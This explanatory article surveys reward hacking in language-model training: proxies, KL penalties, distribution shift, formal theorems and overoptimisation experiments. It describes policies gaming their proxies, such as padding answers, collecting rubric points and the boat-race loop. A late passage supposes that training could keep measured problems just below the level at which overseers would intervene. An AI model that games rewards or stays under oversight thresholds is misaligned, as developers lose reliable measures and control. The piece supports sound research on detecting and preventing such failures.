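# Handling reward proxies that stop tracking the intended goal during AI training

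## Reward proxies, training and distribution shift

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system produces an output, some procedure assigns that output a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-reward outputs more likely. In a board game, the reward can be the result of the game. But nobody knows how to compute the right reward for most of what people want from a chatbot or a coding assistant, such as sound advice or code that a colleague could maintain. Developers instead train on a reward proxy, which they can compute and expect to rise and fall with their intended goal. Sometimes the proxy tracks the goal when training starts but stops doing so later. Training then moves the system away from the goal while the reward keeps rising.

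Researchers call the system in training a policy, which is a rule that gives each possible output a probability based on the input. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates this with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. At first its policy turns the heater on and off at random, and the temperature swings wildly. Over many rounds, the rewards make the policy likely to turn the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. When the policy is a language model, the input is a prompt, the output is a complete answer, and the whole answer usually earns a single reward. In classical reinforcement learning, the reward is a fixed part of the environment, but developers of language models build the reward themselves, so they can get it wrong or change it.

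### Why developers use proxies, and which ones

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that people's real preferences are expensive to collect, noisy and hard to observe, and that qualities like truthfulness have no simple algorithmic definition. Training also produces answers faster than any panel of experts could grade them. In the reasoning stage described in *GLM-5* (2026), the report on a Chinese language model, the policy writes 32 answers to every prompt, and each answer's reward depends on how it compares with the average of the 32. According to *Thomson* (2026), another model report, experts also cannot practicably repeat their review of an automatic grader after every change to its instructions, criteria or underlying model.

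OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that researchers trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress round the course, but the researchers assumed that the score would reflect finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

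For language models, the classic proxy is a reward model, a second model that learns to score answers from people's choices. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, is that the probability of preferring answer A to answer B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). If A scores one point higher than B, the predicted probability that people prefer A is about 73%, and if A scores two points higher, it is about 88%. Developers fit the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that only differences between scores have meaning here, so adding five points to every answer changes no prediction. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce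 answers that such a reward model scores highly. For InstructGPT, the standard early example, OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model.

When a program can check the result, developers often use automatic tests instead, such as unit tests for code or a comparison with the known answer to a mathematics problem. These rewards are less noisy, but they cover only what the program checks. For example, a policy that guesses the correct final number gets the same reward as one that derives it.

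For open-ended work, many developers now ask an AI judge to score each answer against a rubric, a set of written criteria. The idea has roots in Constitutional AI, a method in which a model judges answers against a fixed list of principles. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists medicine, science and the humanities among the fields where developers have since applied rubrics written for each prompt. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the judge's score as the sum of the true reward, the judge's biases (such as a preference for long or flattering answers) and noise. Because the biases don't average out over many answers as the noise does, training can raise the score by producing more of what the judge is biased towards.

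User feedback is the cheapest source of reward data because clicks, copies and skips arrive in large numbers without paid annotators. But *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains that some kinds of answer draw a reaction more readily than others, and that a missing reaction does not mean a bad answer. In *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on chat models in commercial use, predicted thumbs-up agreed well with the developers' main reward model. However, users tended to skip the button when the model asked a clarifying question and to press it after the final answer or during pleasantries at the end of a conversation. A policy trained on thumbs-up would therefore learn to be wordy and ingratiating, so the developers used the signal only to rank candidate answers.

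Most large training runs mix several proxies. The GLM-5 developers, for example, combine fixed rules, reward models that output only a score, and language models that write an evaluation. They describe the rules as precise but narrow, the score-only models as steady but easier to exploit, and the written evaluations as harder to exploit but noisier.

### One cycle of training

In RLHF a cycle runs as follows. The training program draws a prompt from a dataset, and the policy writes an answer. The reward model scores it. A frozen copy of the policy from before training, the reference model, then computes how probable it would have found the same answer. If the policy now finds the answer much more probable than the reference did, the program subtracts a penalty from the score. Finally the algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make answers with a high net score more likely, and the cycle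 begins again with the adjusted policy. Over the whole run, training tries to maximise

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer that the policy π gives to it, r is the proxy score, and E is an average over prompts and answers. The second term contains the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference π_ref by averaging log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over the policy's own answers. An answer that the policy gives ten times as often as the reference did contributes log 10, or about 2.3. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from the reference. At β = 0.1, that answer has to score 0.23 points more to offset the penalty.

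The objective has an exact solution, which Lambert calls the reward-tilted reference in *Lecture 10*. It multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. The smaller β is, the further the policy moves from the original and the more it concentrates probability on the highest-reward answers.

The KL penalty limits how far the policy can go in pursuit of a faulty score, but it does not correct the score. Developers have begun to drop it. The GLM-5 team removed it from reasoning training to speed up improvement, and Lambert notes that recent recipes for the Kimi models have no KL penalty and no reference model. One reason is that automatic tests are harder to exploit than reward models. Where the reward still comes from a judge or a reward model, removing the penalty leaves the policy freer to exploit errors in the score.

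### How a fixed score comes apart from the goal

Suppose a policy gives only three types of answer: careful, brief, and padded. Padded answers are long and neatly formatted but contain little. The figures in this example are invented.

| Answer type | True reward | Proxy score | Share before training | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1.0 | 0.7 | 45% | 30% |
| Brief | 0.5 | 0.4 | 50% | 5% |
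| Padded | 0.2 | 0.9 | 5% | 65% |

Before training, the mean proxy score is 0.45 × 0.7 + 0.50 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.56, and the mean true reward, weighted the same way, is 0.71. The two correlate at about +0.59 across the policy's answers, so the proxy looks like a rough but usable guide. After training, the mean proxy score rises to 0.815, while the mean true reward falls to 0.455 and the correlation is about −0.71. The correlation changed because the mix of answers changed, while the scoring stayed the same. Most of the variety was at first between careful and brief answers, which the proxy ranks correctly, and later between careful and padded answers, which it ranks in the wrong order.

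The true reward can rise before it declines. For the same starting mix, the formula for the best policy gives 65% careful, 16% brief and 19% padded answers at β = 0.2, and the mean true reward rises from 0.71 to 0.76. At β = 0.1 it drops to 0.64. At β = 0.05 padded answers make up 86% and the true reward is 0.31. The mean proxy score climbs throughout, from 0.56 to 0.69, 0.78 and 0.87. Light training mostly replaces brief answers with careful ones, because careful answers were common at the start. Stronger training increases the share of padded answers, which were rare at first, until they are the majority. Overoptimisation means training past the point where the true reward starts to fall while the proxy score keeps rising. Experiments with real reward models show the same rise and fall in true reward. Reward hacking is the broader term for gaining proxy reward in a way that does not serve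 the intended goal.

Earlier studies cited in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) found that reward models give higher scores to longer and more heavily formatted responses. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes medical training in which a judge added up points for separate criteria, so a policy could miss the one decision that mattered and make up the points with advice nobody had asked for. The answers covered more and more of the rubric, but they became less appropriate than the untrained model's by physicians' criteria that played no part in the training. Without such a held-out measure, a check of quality that never serves as a reward, the developers would have seen only the rising score.

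### Where the shift comes from

Distribution shift occurs when the inputs or outputs a proxy has to score differ from those developers used to build or check it. In the three-answer example, training itself causes the shift. Liu and colleagues make the general point that a reward model learns from one distribution of answers while the optimised policy produces another, and accuracy on the first does not guarantee accuracy on the second.

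*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, reports an experiment in which a reward model picked the better answer 72.3% of the time on familiar material. Its accuracy fell to 65.7% when the researchers replaced some words in the answers with random ones, and to 70.3% when they translated the prompts into other languages. Both drops are modest, but random words and translations expose a reward model's errors only by chance, whereas training favours the answers that the model scores too highly.

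Shift can also come from outside, as when developers add new kinds of task or different people start to use the system. The people whose preferences define the goal may also change their minds. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 participants over three to five sessions which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. On average, participants changed their answer to the same scenario about 6 to 20% of the time, and models trained on a person's earlier answers tended to predict the later ones less well. Some of this was due to fatigue or inattention, which a proxy should ignore, but some may have been a real change of view.

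An AI judge can also change when its provider releases a new version. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) compared earlier and later versions of Claude Opus and Gemini as reviewers of the same scientific papers. Acceptance rates fell by 52 and 53 percentage points with the later versions. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, found that severity shifted with all five updates it examined, but in no consistent direction.

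A change in a judge's average score doesn't show what matters most for training. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, distinguish three possible effects of changing the judge: all scores move up or down together, some answers trade places in the ranking, or the judge stops telling answers apart. They had old and new versions of three open models score a fixed set of research proposals. The new Qwen model was mainly more lenient. The new Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote a specific and sensible comment on each. None of these judges was serving as a training reward, but the effects on training can be worked out from how the reward is calculated. When the reward depends on how an answer compares with the average of its group, a uniform rise in scores cancels out, but a changed ranking trains the policy towards something else,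 and identical scores give it nothing to learn from.

Rescoring a stored set of old answers helps locate the cause. If the scores differ from the original ones, the judge has changed. If they are the same, as they would be in the three-answer example, the change is in the policy, its tasks or what people want.

### Wrong from the start, or only later

The padded answers would have scored 0.9 before training too, so in one sense the proxy in the example was always wrong. Lambert takes this view of overoptimisation in general. He contrasts it with overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones by the same measure. An overoptimised policy does score better on the measure, but the measure was never quite right. Still, developers who had tested the proxy on the answers the policy was giving at the time would have found it adequate, and they would have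 been partly right, because a proxy's adequacy depends on the range of outputs it is used to score.

It is more useful to ask whether the proxy already failed on the outputs that existed when training began. The thumbs-up signal did, because users' habits had skewed it before any policy trained on it, and a check before training can catch that kind of fault. The boat race is less clear. OpenAI remarks that most people would try to complete the course, and for those players the score may have been a fair measure of a good race. Zhang and Yang's Mistral judges are the clearest case of a usable proxy that became unusable. The old version separated sound proposals from flawed ones by 0.73 standard deviations, and the new one by 0.24. Going back to the old version would repair that damage, but it would not help in the three-answer example, where the old and new scores are the same. Only repeated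 checks on fresh answers during training would have revealed the problem there.

Developers who find that a reward proxy has stopped tracking the intended goal can suspend, reweight or replace it. Suspending it means they stop training on it for the whole run, for one kind of task or for single samples. Reweighting keeps the score but changes how much its parts, its training data or single samples count. Replacing it means training on a new or repaired score from some point on. For any of these, someone has to decide when the evidence is bad enough to act. Developers with a release date to meet could delay a change, or pick the one that makes their results look best. The evidence also comes from the policy's own outputs, so training may come to favour outputs that keep the measured problem just below the level that would prompt anyone to step in, whether or not the system has anything like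 an intention to do so.

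## Mathematical results on when a proxy separates from the goal

### Unhackable proxies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy and the true reward hackable if, for even one pair of policies a system might follow, one policy has the higher average proxy score and the other has the higher average true reward. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising the average proxy score during training can never lower the average true reward.

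Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, for an owner who cares equally about all three. A proxy that gives one point each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it ignores the kitchen. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy can therefore leave things out and still be unhackable, as long as the omitted things together don't outweigh any single thing it includes.

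That robot chooses among eight fixed plans, whereas a language model spreads probability over many possible answers. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all such policies, a proxy is unhackable only in trivial cases, when it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does or when one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. This is because a policy's average reward is a weighted sum of scores, so the sizes of the scores matter as well as their order.

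If a new proxy scores the same careful, brief and padded answers 1.0, 0.9 and 0.2, it ranks them in the same order as their true rewards of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.2. But a policy that always answers briefly has a proxy score of 0.9 and a true reward of 0.5, while a policy that gives careful answers half the time and padded answers the other half averages 0.6 on both. Switching from the mixed policy to the brief one therefore raises the proxy score and lowers the true reward. To rule out every such pair here, the proxy would have to equal the true reward multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant.

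The same proof still applies if the policies are limited to those that already score well on the proxy, or to those that are nearly deterministic. Useful unhackable proxies exist for any finite list of policies that differ in behaviour, but training adjusts probabilities continuously, so it isn't limited to such a list.

Almost every practical proxy is therefore hackable, so the label is uninformative about any particular one. In the example just given, the policy with the highest proxy score always answers carefully, which is also the best policy under the true reward. As *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out, hackability doesn't tell us whether the trained policy performs well or badly. Skalse and colleagues agree that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts policies with low proxy scores and high true reward even when training on the proxy would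 be very unlikely to find them.

The true reward can also follow different paths during optimisation of an imperfect proxy. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) reports four patterns that Khalaf and colleagues derived for methods that select among a model's answers: the true reward can improve steadily, rise and then fall, decline immediately, or decline and then improve.

### A correlation that breaks under training

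*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a reference policy, such as the language model before reinforcement learning. The reference policy represents the ordinary range of behaviour a designer has in mind when picking a score that correlates with the goal. A score counts as a proxy if its correlation r with the true reward is positive over the reference policy's behaviour. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns a lower true reward than the reference policy.

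In one simulation, a few self-driving cars regulate traffic among human drivers. The goal is to keep total commuting time low, and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated under normal driving. A policy trained on speed alone learned to block the on-ramps, so that cars on the highway moved freely while those on the ramps stood still. It did about 25 times worse on commuting time than the reference policy. The same pattern appeared in simulations of pandemic policy and insulin dosing, and in RLHF with a large reward model used in place of the true reward.

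The definition also yields a guarantee. Write σ_R and σ_P for the standard deviations of the true reward and the proxy under the reference policy. For any policy π that produces only outputs the reference policy could also produce,

(gain in true reward) / σ_R ≥ (1/r) · [ (gain in proxy score) / σ_P − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ]

The chi-squared divergence χ² is another measure of how far the policy has moved from the reference policy. It is the average of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) − 1 over the trained policy's answers. The bound improves as the proxy score rises and worsens as the policy moves away from the reference. When the correlation is weaker, the same movement worsens the bound more.

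In the three-answer example with the original proxy, the correlation r is 0.59. Training at β = 0.2 gives a χ² of about 0.74, and the formula guarantees that the true reward rises by at least 0.045. It actually rises by 0.054. For the heavily trained policy that gives 65% padded answers, χ² is about 7.7, and the formula allows the true reward to fall by up to 0.32. It actually falls by 0.255. A proxy with a moderate correlation can therefore be safe to train on for a while, and in this example the formula correctly distinguishes the training that raises the true reward from the training that lowers it.

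KL divergence would be a poor substitute for χ² in this formula. If the policy gives an answer 1,000 times as often as the reference policy does, that answer contributes 999 to the average that makes up χ², but only 6.9 to the KL divergence. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore recommend penalising χ². The change made little difference in their RLHF experiment. The best true reward was 16.94 with χ² and 16.81 with KL, a gap smaller than the spread between training runs with KL. The reference policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty reached 9.16.

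For agents that act over many steps, they argue that the penalty should apply to the situations a policy reaches as well as to its choices in each one. In their insulin simulation, a policy that gave only slightly less insulin at each step looked close to the reference policy, but the patients' glucose levels drifted far outside the healthy range.

This result is difficult to use during training for two reasons. First, estimating r requires a trusted measure of the true reward on at least a sample of outputs. Second, the correlation provides little information about outputs that the reference policy rarely produces. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, work out the worst true reward compatible with a given correlation, and find that it can be arbitrarily bad on outputs the reference policy never produces. A language model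 gives every answer some probability, so formally the guarantee always applies. But if the reference policy gave an answer once in a million times and the trained policy gives it half the time, χ² is about 250,000 and the bound is too loose to be useful.

Laidlaw and colleagues' definition also counts a decline as reward hacking only once the true reward drops below its starting value. In the three-answer example, where the true reward rises before it falls, training has by then lost everything it had gained. Developers who want to keep the gains therefore have to watch for the peak in true reward.

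### Why more of the original labels may not help

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows why collecting more human judgements can fail to fix a faulty reward model if the judgements are about the starting policy's answers.

Let θ stand for the reward model's parameters, and let L₁(θ) be its average error in predicting people's choices between pairs of answers from the starting policy. With unlimited labels, fitting the model finds θ°, the parameters that make L₁ as small as possible. After i steps of training, the policy gives different answers, and the reward model has to score those. Let Lᵢ(θ) be its error on pairs from this later policy, and let θ* be the parameters that minimise Lᵢ. Because θ* is the minimum,

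Lᵢ(θ°) ≥ Lᵢ(θ*)

The two sides are equal at the first step, when the policies are the same. They are also equal if some setting of the parameters reproduces people's preferences exactly, since that setting is best for every mix of answers. Otherwise, θ° generally fits the later policy's answers worse than θ* does. More labels on the starting policy's answers only make the estimate of θ° more precise. The estimate is therefore inconsistent, meaning that it doesn't approach the right value even with unlimited data. The policy updates computed from it are generally inconsistent too.

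A deliberately crude reward model shows the effect. Suppose that brief, careful and padded answers have lengths of 1, 2 and 3, and that the model can only learn how many points to add per unit of length. People choose according to the true rewards, and the mixes of answers are the same as in the earlier example. Padded answers are rare at the start, so most informative comparisons are between careful and brief ones. The longer answer usually wins, and the best fit is about +0.23 points per unit of length, which even a million more labels from the starting policy would not change. Training on that score favours padding. Once padded answers make up 65% of the mix, most informative comparisons are between padded and careful ones, and the best fit is about −0.49.

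If this reward model could learn a separate score for each type of answer, unlimited labels from the starting policy would be enough, because even the rare padded answers would appear often enough to get the right score. The argument therefore assumes that no setting of the parameters matches human preferences exactly. Ackermann and colleagues consider this the normal case, which is reasonable, although a large reward model may come close enough for the remaining error to be small. Their inequality shows that a lasting error is possible but not how large it is, and the true reward does not necessarily fall when the fit gets worse.

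A limited budget adds another problem, though the argument doesn't depend on it. The original labels may include very few of the answers that will matter later. Whether or not the budget is limited, labels are more useful when they concern the current policy's answers. Ackermann and colleagues also propose reweighting the old labels to resemble a sample from the current policy, which avoids the cost of new ones.

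### Errors that a KL penalty cannot contain

Developers use the KL penalty to keep the policy close to outputs on which the proxy is reliable. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this protection can fail completely. They write the proxy score as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. Whether the protection fails depends on how common very large errors are under the starting policy.

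A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a level t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Suppose the chance of a proxy error above t is 1/t³, so that an error above 1,000 occurs once in a billion answers. If the policy changes so that such errors occur once in a thousand answers, and little else changes, the average proxy score rises by about 1.5 points, while the KL divergence from the original policy is only about 0.013. Raising the frequency of errors above a million from one in 10¹⁸ answers to one in a million gives the same 1.5-point gain at a KL divergence of about 0.00003. Going further into the tail can make the average proxy score arbitrarily high and the divergence arbitrarily small.

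Nearly all the answers are still ones the starting policy would have given, so the average true reward stays close to its starting value, as long as the true reward is light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. "Catastrophic" here means only that training achieves nothing of value.

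This trick doesn't work when errors are light-tailed. If the chance of an error above t is e^−t, then making one in a thousand answers have an error above 1,000 raises the average error by about 1 point and requires a KL divergence of about 1. Using larger, rarer errors doesn't reduce the KL divergence needed per point. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true reward and the error are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then relaxing the KL penalty makes the true reward grow without limit.

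The error must be independent of the true reward, because even an unbiased, light-tailed proxy can fail if its errors are larger for some kinds of answer than for others. In one counterexample, the true reward follows a bell curve around zero, and the error averages zero at every level of quality. But the error varies widely for middling answers and is absent for very good and very bad ones. The highest proxy scores then come almost entirely from middling answers with large positive errors, so selecting ever higher scores brings the average true reward back to zero.

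Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly found none. The scores that Starling 7B, the larger model, gave to 16,000 generated answers were close to a bell curve. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring sequence they found 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 points at a KL divergence of about 13. They did not search the whole space, so these results do not rule out heavy tails, even in those two models. Overoptimisation still occurs with reward models in practice, and they suspect the main reason is that the error and the true reward are not independent.

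The theorem also shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a KL penalty is more likely to increase both the reward and the divergence than to end at a policy with almost no divergence. Any reward with fixed limits, such as a pass-or-fail test or a judge's mark out of ten, avoids the problem. Cutting off extreme scores can do the same for a reward model, although it would be a mistake where extreme outcomes matter, as in financial trading. In practice, a small KL divergence is no evidence that the proxy still tracks the goal. In the first example above, χ² would have been about 1,000.

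### What happens to qualities that the proxy leaves out

A proxy can be wrong even without statistical error if it measures some qualities perfectly and ignores others. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by a list of attributes, all of which people want more of. Limited resources force trade-offs between them, and the proxy covers only some. If optimisation settled at a state where an omitted attribute was still above its lowest possible value, lowering that attribute slightly would free resources for something the proxy does count. The proxy score would then rise, so optimisation could not have settled there. Therefore, if full optimisation settles anywhere, it drives every omitted attribute to its minimum.

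They illustrate the model with a content recommendation system. The attributes are advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value is their sum, and the resource limit is that their squares add up to at most 100. If no attribute can fall below zero, the best allocation is 5 for each, which gives a true value of 20. Optimizing a proxy that counts only revenue and engagement gives about 7.1 for each of those and zero for the others, which lowers the true value to about 14.1.

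*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) cites a related proof by Wang and Huang that an agent must under-invest in qualities its evaluation omits. Neither result implies that people end up worse off than before. Optimising the faulty proxy raises the total for a recommender that starts at 3 on all four attributes (a total of 12), but lowers it for one that starts at 4.5 on each (a total of 18).

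In their main theorem, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that, for any level of value, the states that reach it within the resource limit form a closed and bounded (compact) set. They show that optimising the proxy then eventually pushes the true value below any given level, provided that an attribute the proxy omits can fall far enough.

In the forthcoming paper *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth argues that this condition misses what makes proxies fail. It is too weak, because the harm follows only if the omitted attribute can fall far enough, and in reality it may reach a lower limit first. It is also too strong, because it rules out every measure of value that has a lower limit, and proxies can fail even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

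Neth proposes two replacements. Minimal Balance requires that the best achievable state has at least one omitted attribute above its minimum. If this holds, optimising the proxy misses the best state. Actual Balance requires that some omitted attribute is above its minimum now, and that every achievable state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present. If this holds, fully optimising the proxy leaves people worse off than doing nothing. The recommender that starts at 4.5 on each attribute meets Actual Balance because, with any one attribute at zero, the best possible total is about 17.3, below the starting total of 18.

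Both objections are sound, and Actual Balance is easier to apply than the original condition. For example, a developer whose proxy ignores truthfulness can ask whether a completely untruthful model could ever be better than the present one, however high it scored on everything else, and the answer is usually obvious. But the condition is sufficient, not necessary. A recommender that starts at 4 on each attribute, with a total of 16, does not meet it, yet optimising the proxy still makes the recommender worse.

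Neth also keeps the assumptions that fit real training least well. The result describes where optimisation ends, and Neth acknowledges that it doesn't show how soon the harm begins. Developers usually stop training long before optimisation ends, and a KL penalty changes where it would end. The model also assumes that any loss in an omitted quality frees resources for the proxy, but some qualities may take no resources to keep, or may even improve along with the proxy score. The model gives a reason to expect pressure on omitted qualities, but a developer can't use it to predict when a particular run will start causing harm.

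Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that changing the proxy over time can avoid the problem. Their method repeatedly builds a new proxy from the attributes to which the true value is currently most and least sensitive, while holding the others constant. Neth objects that this requires measuring every attribute and its effect on the true value, and that anyone who could do so would have little need for a proxy. Neth instead proposes optimising the proxy until the true value starts to fall, then stopping to look for a better proxy. This requires knowing only whether the true value is rising or falling, although even that can be hard to tell when harm appears late or has other causes. Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule of this general kind for reinforcement learning.

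### Reward errors that do no harm, or help

Most of the results so far compare policies regardless of which ones training is likely to reach. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analyse the training process itself in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. In their simplest setting, training pushes an answer up or down with a strength equal to the answer's current probability multiplied by the difference between its reward and the policy's average reward. Three kinds of error follow from this rule.

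Some proxy errors are harmless. If an answer's proxy score is below the policy's average, training generally makes the answer rarer, and it matters little whether the score should have been slightly or far below. Errors on very improbable answers also have almost no effect at first, because training changes an answer's probability in proportion to how probable it already is. But the initial probability needed to keep these errors harmless shrinks exponentially with training time. In the earlier example, padded answers took over even though they made up only 5% of answers at the start.

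Other errors speed up learning. Suppose the best answer has a true reward of 1, a mediocre answer 0.8 and all the rest −1, with starting probabilities of 1%, 30% and 69%. The average reward is −0.44. Training pushes each answer's probability up or down in proportion to that probability times the answer's reward relative to the average. The push is 0.01 × 1.44, or about 0.014, for the best answer and 0.30 × 1.24, or about 0.37, for the mediocre one, so the policy comes to give mostly mediocre answers. As its average reward approaches 0.8, the best answer has little advantage left and very little probability, and progress almost stops. Shang and colleagues prove that this delay can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough at the start. If the proxy wrongly scores the mediocre answer at −1, only the best answer gets an upward push, and the policy learns it without this delay.

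The familiar harmful error is scoring a bad answer above the best one. Giving a bad answer a middling score can also do harm if the policy often produces that answer at the start of training. The policy can then get stuck on it, as it would on a mediocre answer, even though the proxy still ranks the best answer first.

Disagreement between proxy and goal is therefore not enough to justify changing the proxy. Correcting the mediocre answer's low score would make the proxy more accurate but slow down training. It is more useful to check whether wrongly scored answers are becoming more common. The proofs assume a simplified policy, a single prompt and exactly calculated updates. They also assume that rewards stay within a fixed range, so they don't contradict the heavy-tailed result. Shang and colleagues also tested their ideas on real language models, with mixed results.

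In one experiment, researchers trained four small language models, each with 13 different reward models. A further reward model served as the true reward. They compared ways of predicting which of the 13 would produce the largest gain in true reward. The standard measure, ranking accuracy, is the share of comparisons in which the reward model puts the better answer first. A version that ignored probably harmless errors usually predicted the gains better, but its correlation with them stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings.

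In the other experiment, Shang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to follow two instructions at once, giving either half a point for each instruction followed (partial credit) or one point only for following both (all-or-nothing). When one instruction was much easier at the start, partial credit could lead the model to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach it both. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. But in some other cases with one easy and one hard instruction, partial credit succeeded and the all-or-nothing reward failed, so knowing how likely the model is to follow each instruction at the start isn't enough to choose between the rewards.

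## Experiments that measure when a proxy stops tracking the goal

The mathematical results explain how a proxy can fail, but not when it will fail in a particular training run. Collecting human ratings at every stage of a run would cost too much, so researchers usually measure this with a trusted score, called the gold score, that stands in for the goal. They train the policy on a weaker proxy and regularly check its answers with the gold score, which they use only for evaluation.

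Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) set the pattern for these experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They replaced human annotators with a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which provided the gold score. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained the proxies, which were smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels.

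### Overoptimisation curves

Gao and colleagues optimised against each proxy using reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy unchanged and instead draws n answers to a prompt, then keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The kept answers have a KL divergence from the starting policy of log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.8 for n = 16 and 10 for n = 60,000.

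Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and let R be the gain in gold score over the starting policy. For best-of-n sampling, the results fit the formula

R(d) = d(α − βd)

The coefficient α sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. The true reward peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β).

Suppose that α = 1 and β = 0.2 (invented values). The gain then peaks at 1.25, when d = 2.5. This is a KL divergence of 6.25, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. Picking the best of 16 already gives a gain of 0.99, and picking the best of 60,000 gives 1.16. In this example, most of the benefit comes early, and going somewhat past the peak reduces the gain only slightly.

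Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000 and only then tested it up to n = 60,000, where it still predicted the gold scores well. For reinforcement learning, a different formula fits better:

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients have different values for reinforcement learning, and the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1). The formula probably doesn't hold near the starting policy, because its slope at d = 0 is infinite. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach the same gain, so the KL divergence at which one method peaks can't be used to predict where the other will peak.

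Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the true reward of policies trained against them peaked later and higher. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but the true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. Adding a KL penalty didn't improve the true reward at any given KL divergence and had much the same effect as stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

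They found no simple formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. They find that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the policy may use. While K is below about log M, further optimisation helps. Beyond that, the data is the limit, and more optimisation risks lowering the true reward. The formula explained 97 to 99% of the variation in their results.

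By this formula, adding more labels postpones overoptimisation only slightly. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises log M from 9.2 to 11.5 and the limit on the gain by only about 12%. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n sampling and a direct reweighting of the starting policy's probabilities, so their values for K may not apply to reinforcement learning.

### How reward models lose accuracy during training

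Another way to monitor a proxy is to test how well it ranks the policy's current answers. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) did this every 50 steps while training policies to summarise Reddit posts. They counted how often the proxy and a gold model preferred the same summary from a newly generated pair, where chance agreement is 50%.

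The accuracy of a proxy built on Pythia 1B, a small open language model, fell towards 50% as the policy moved away from its starting point. The gold score peaked at a KL divergence of about 100 and then collapsed, while the proxy score kept rising. Before this training, the gold model scored the policy's summary higher than a human-written one 15.7% of the time. That share peaked at 55.8% during training but fell to 21.0% by the end.

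Ono and colleagues also report that smaller reward models lose accuracy faster. A proxy with 1 billion parameters and one with 2.8 billion started out about equally accurate, but the smaller one lost accuracy much sooner. This agrees with the earlier finding that larger proxies have a smaller β. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward model's size, because the two policies also differed in size and each was evaluated with a different gold model.

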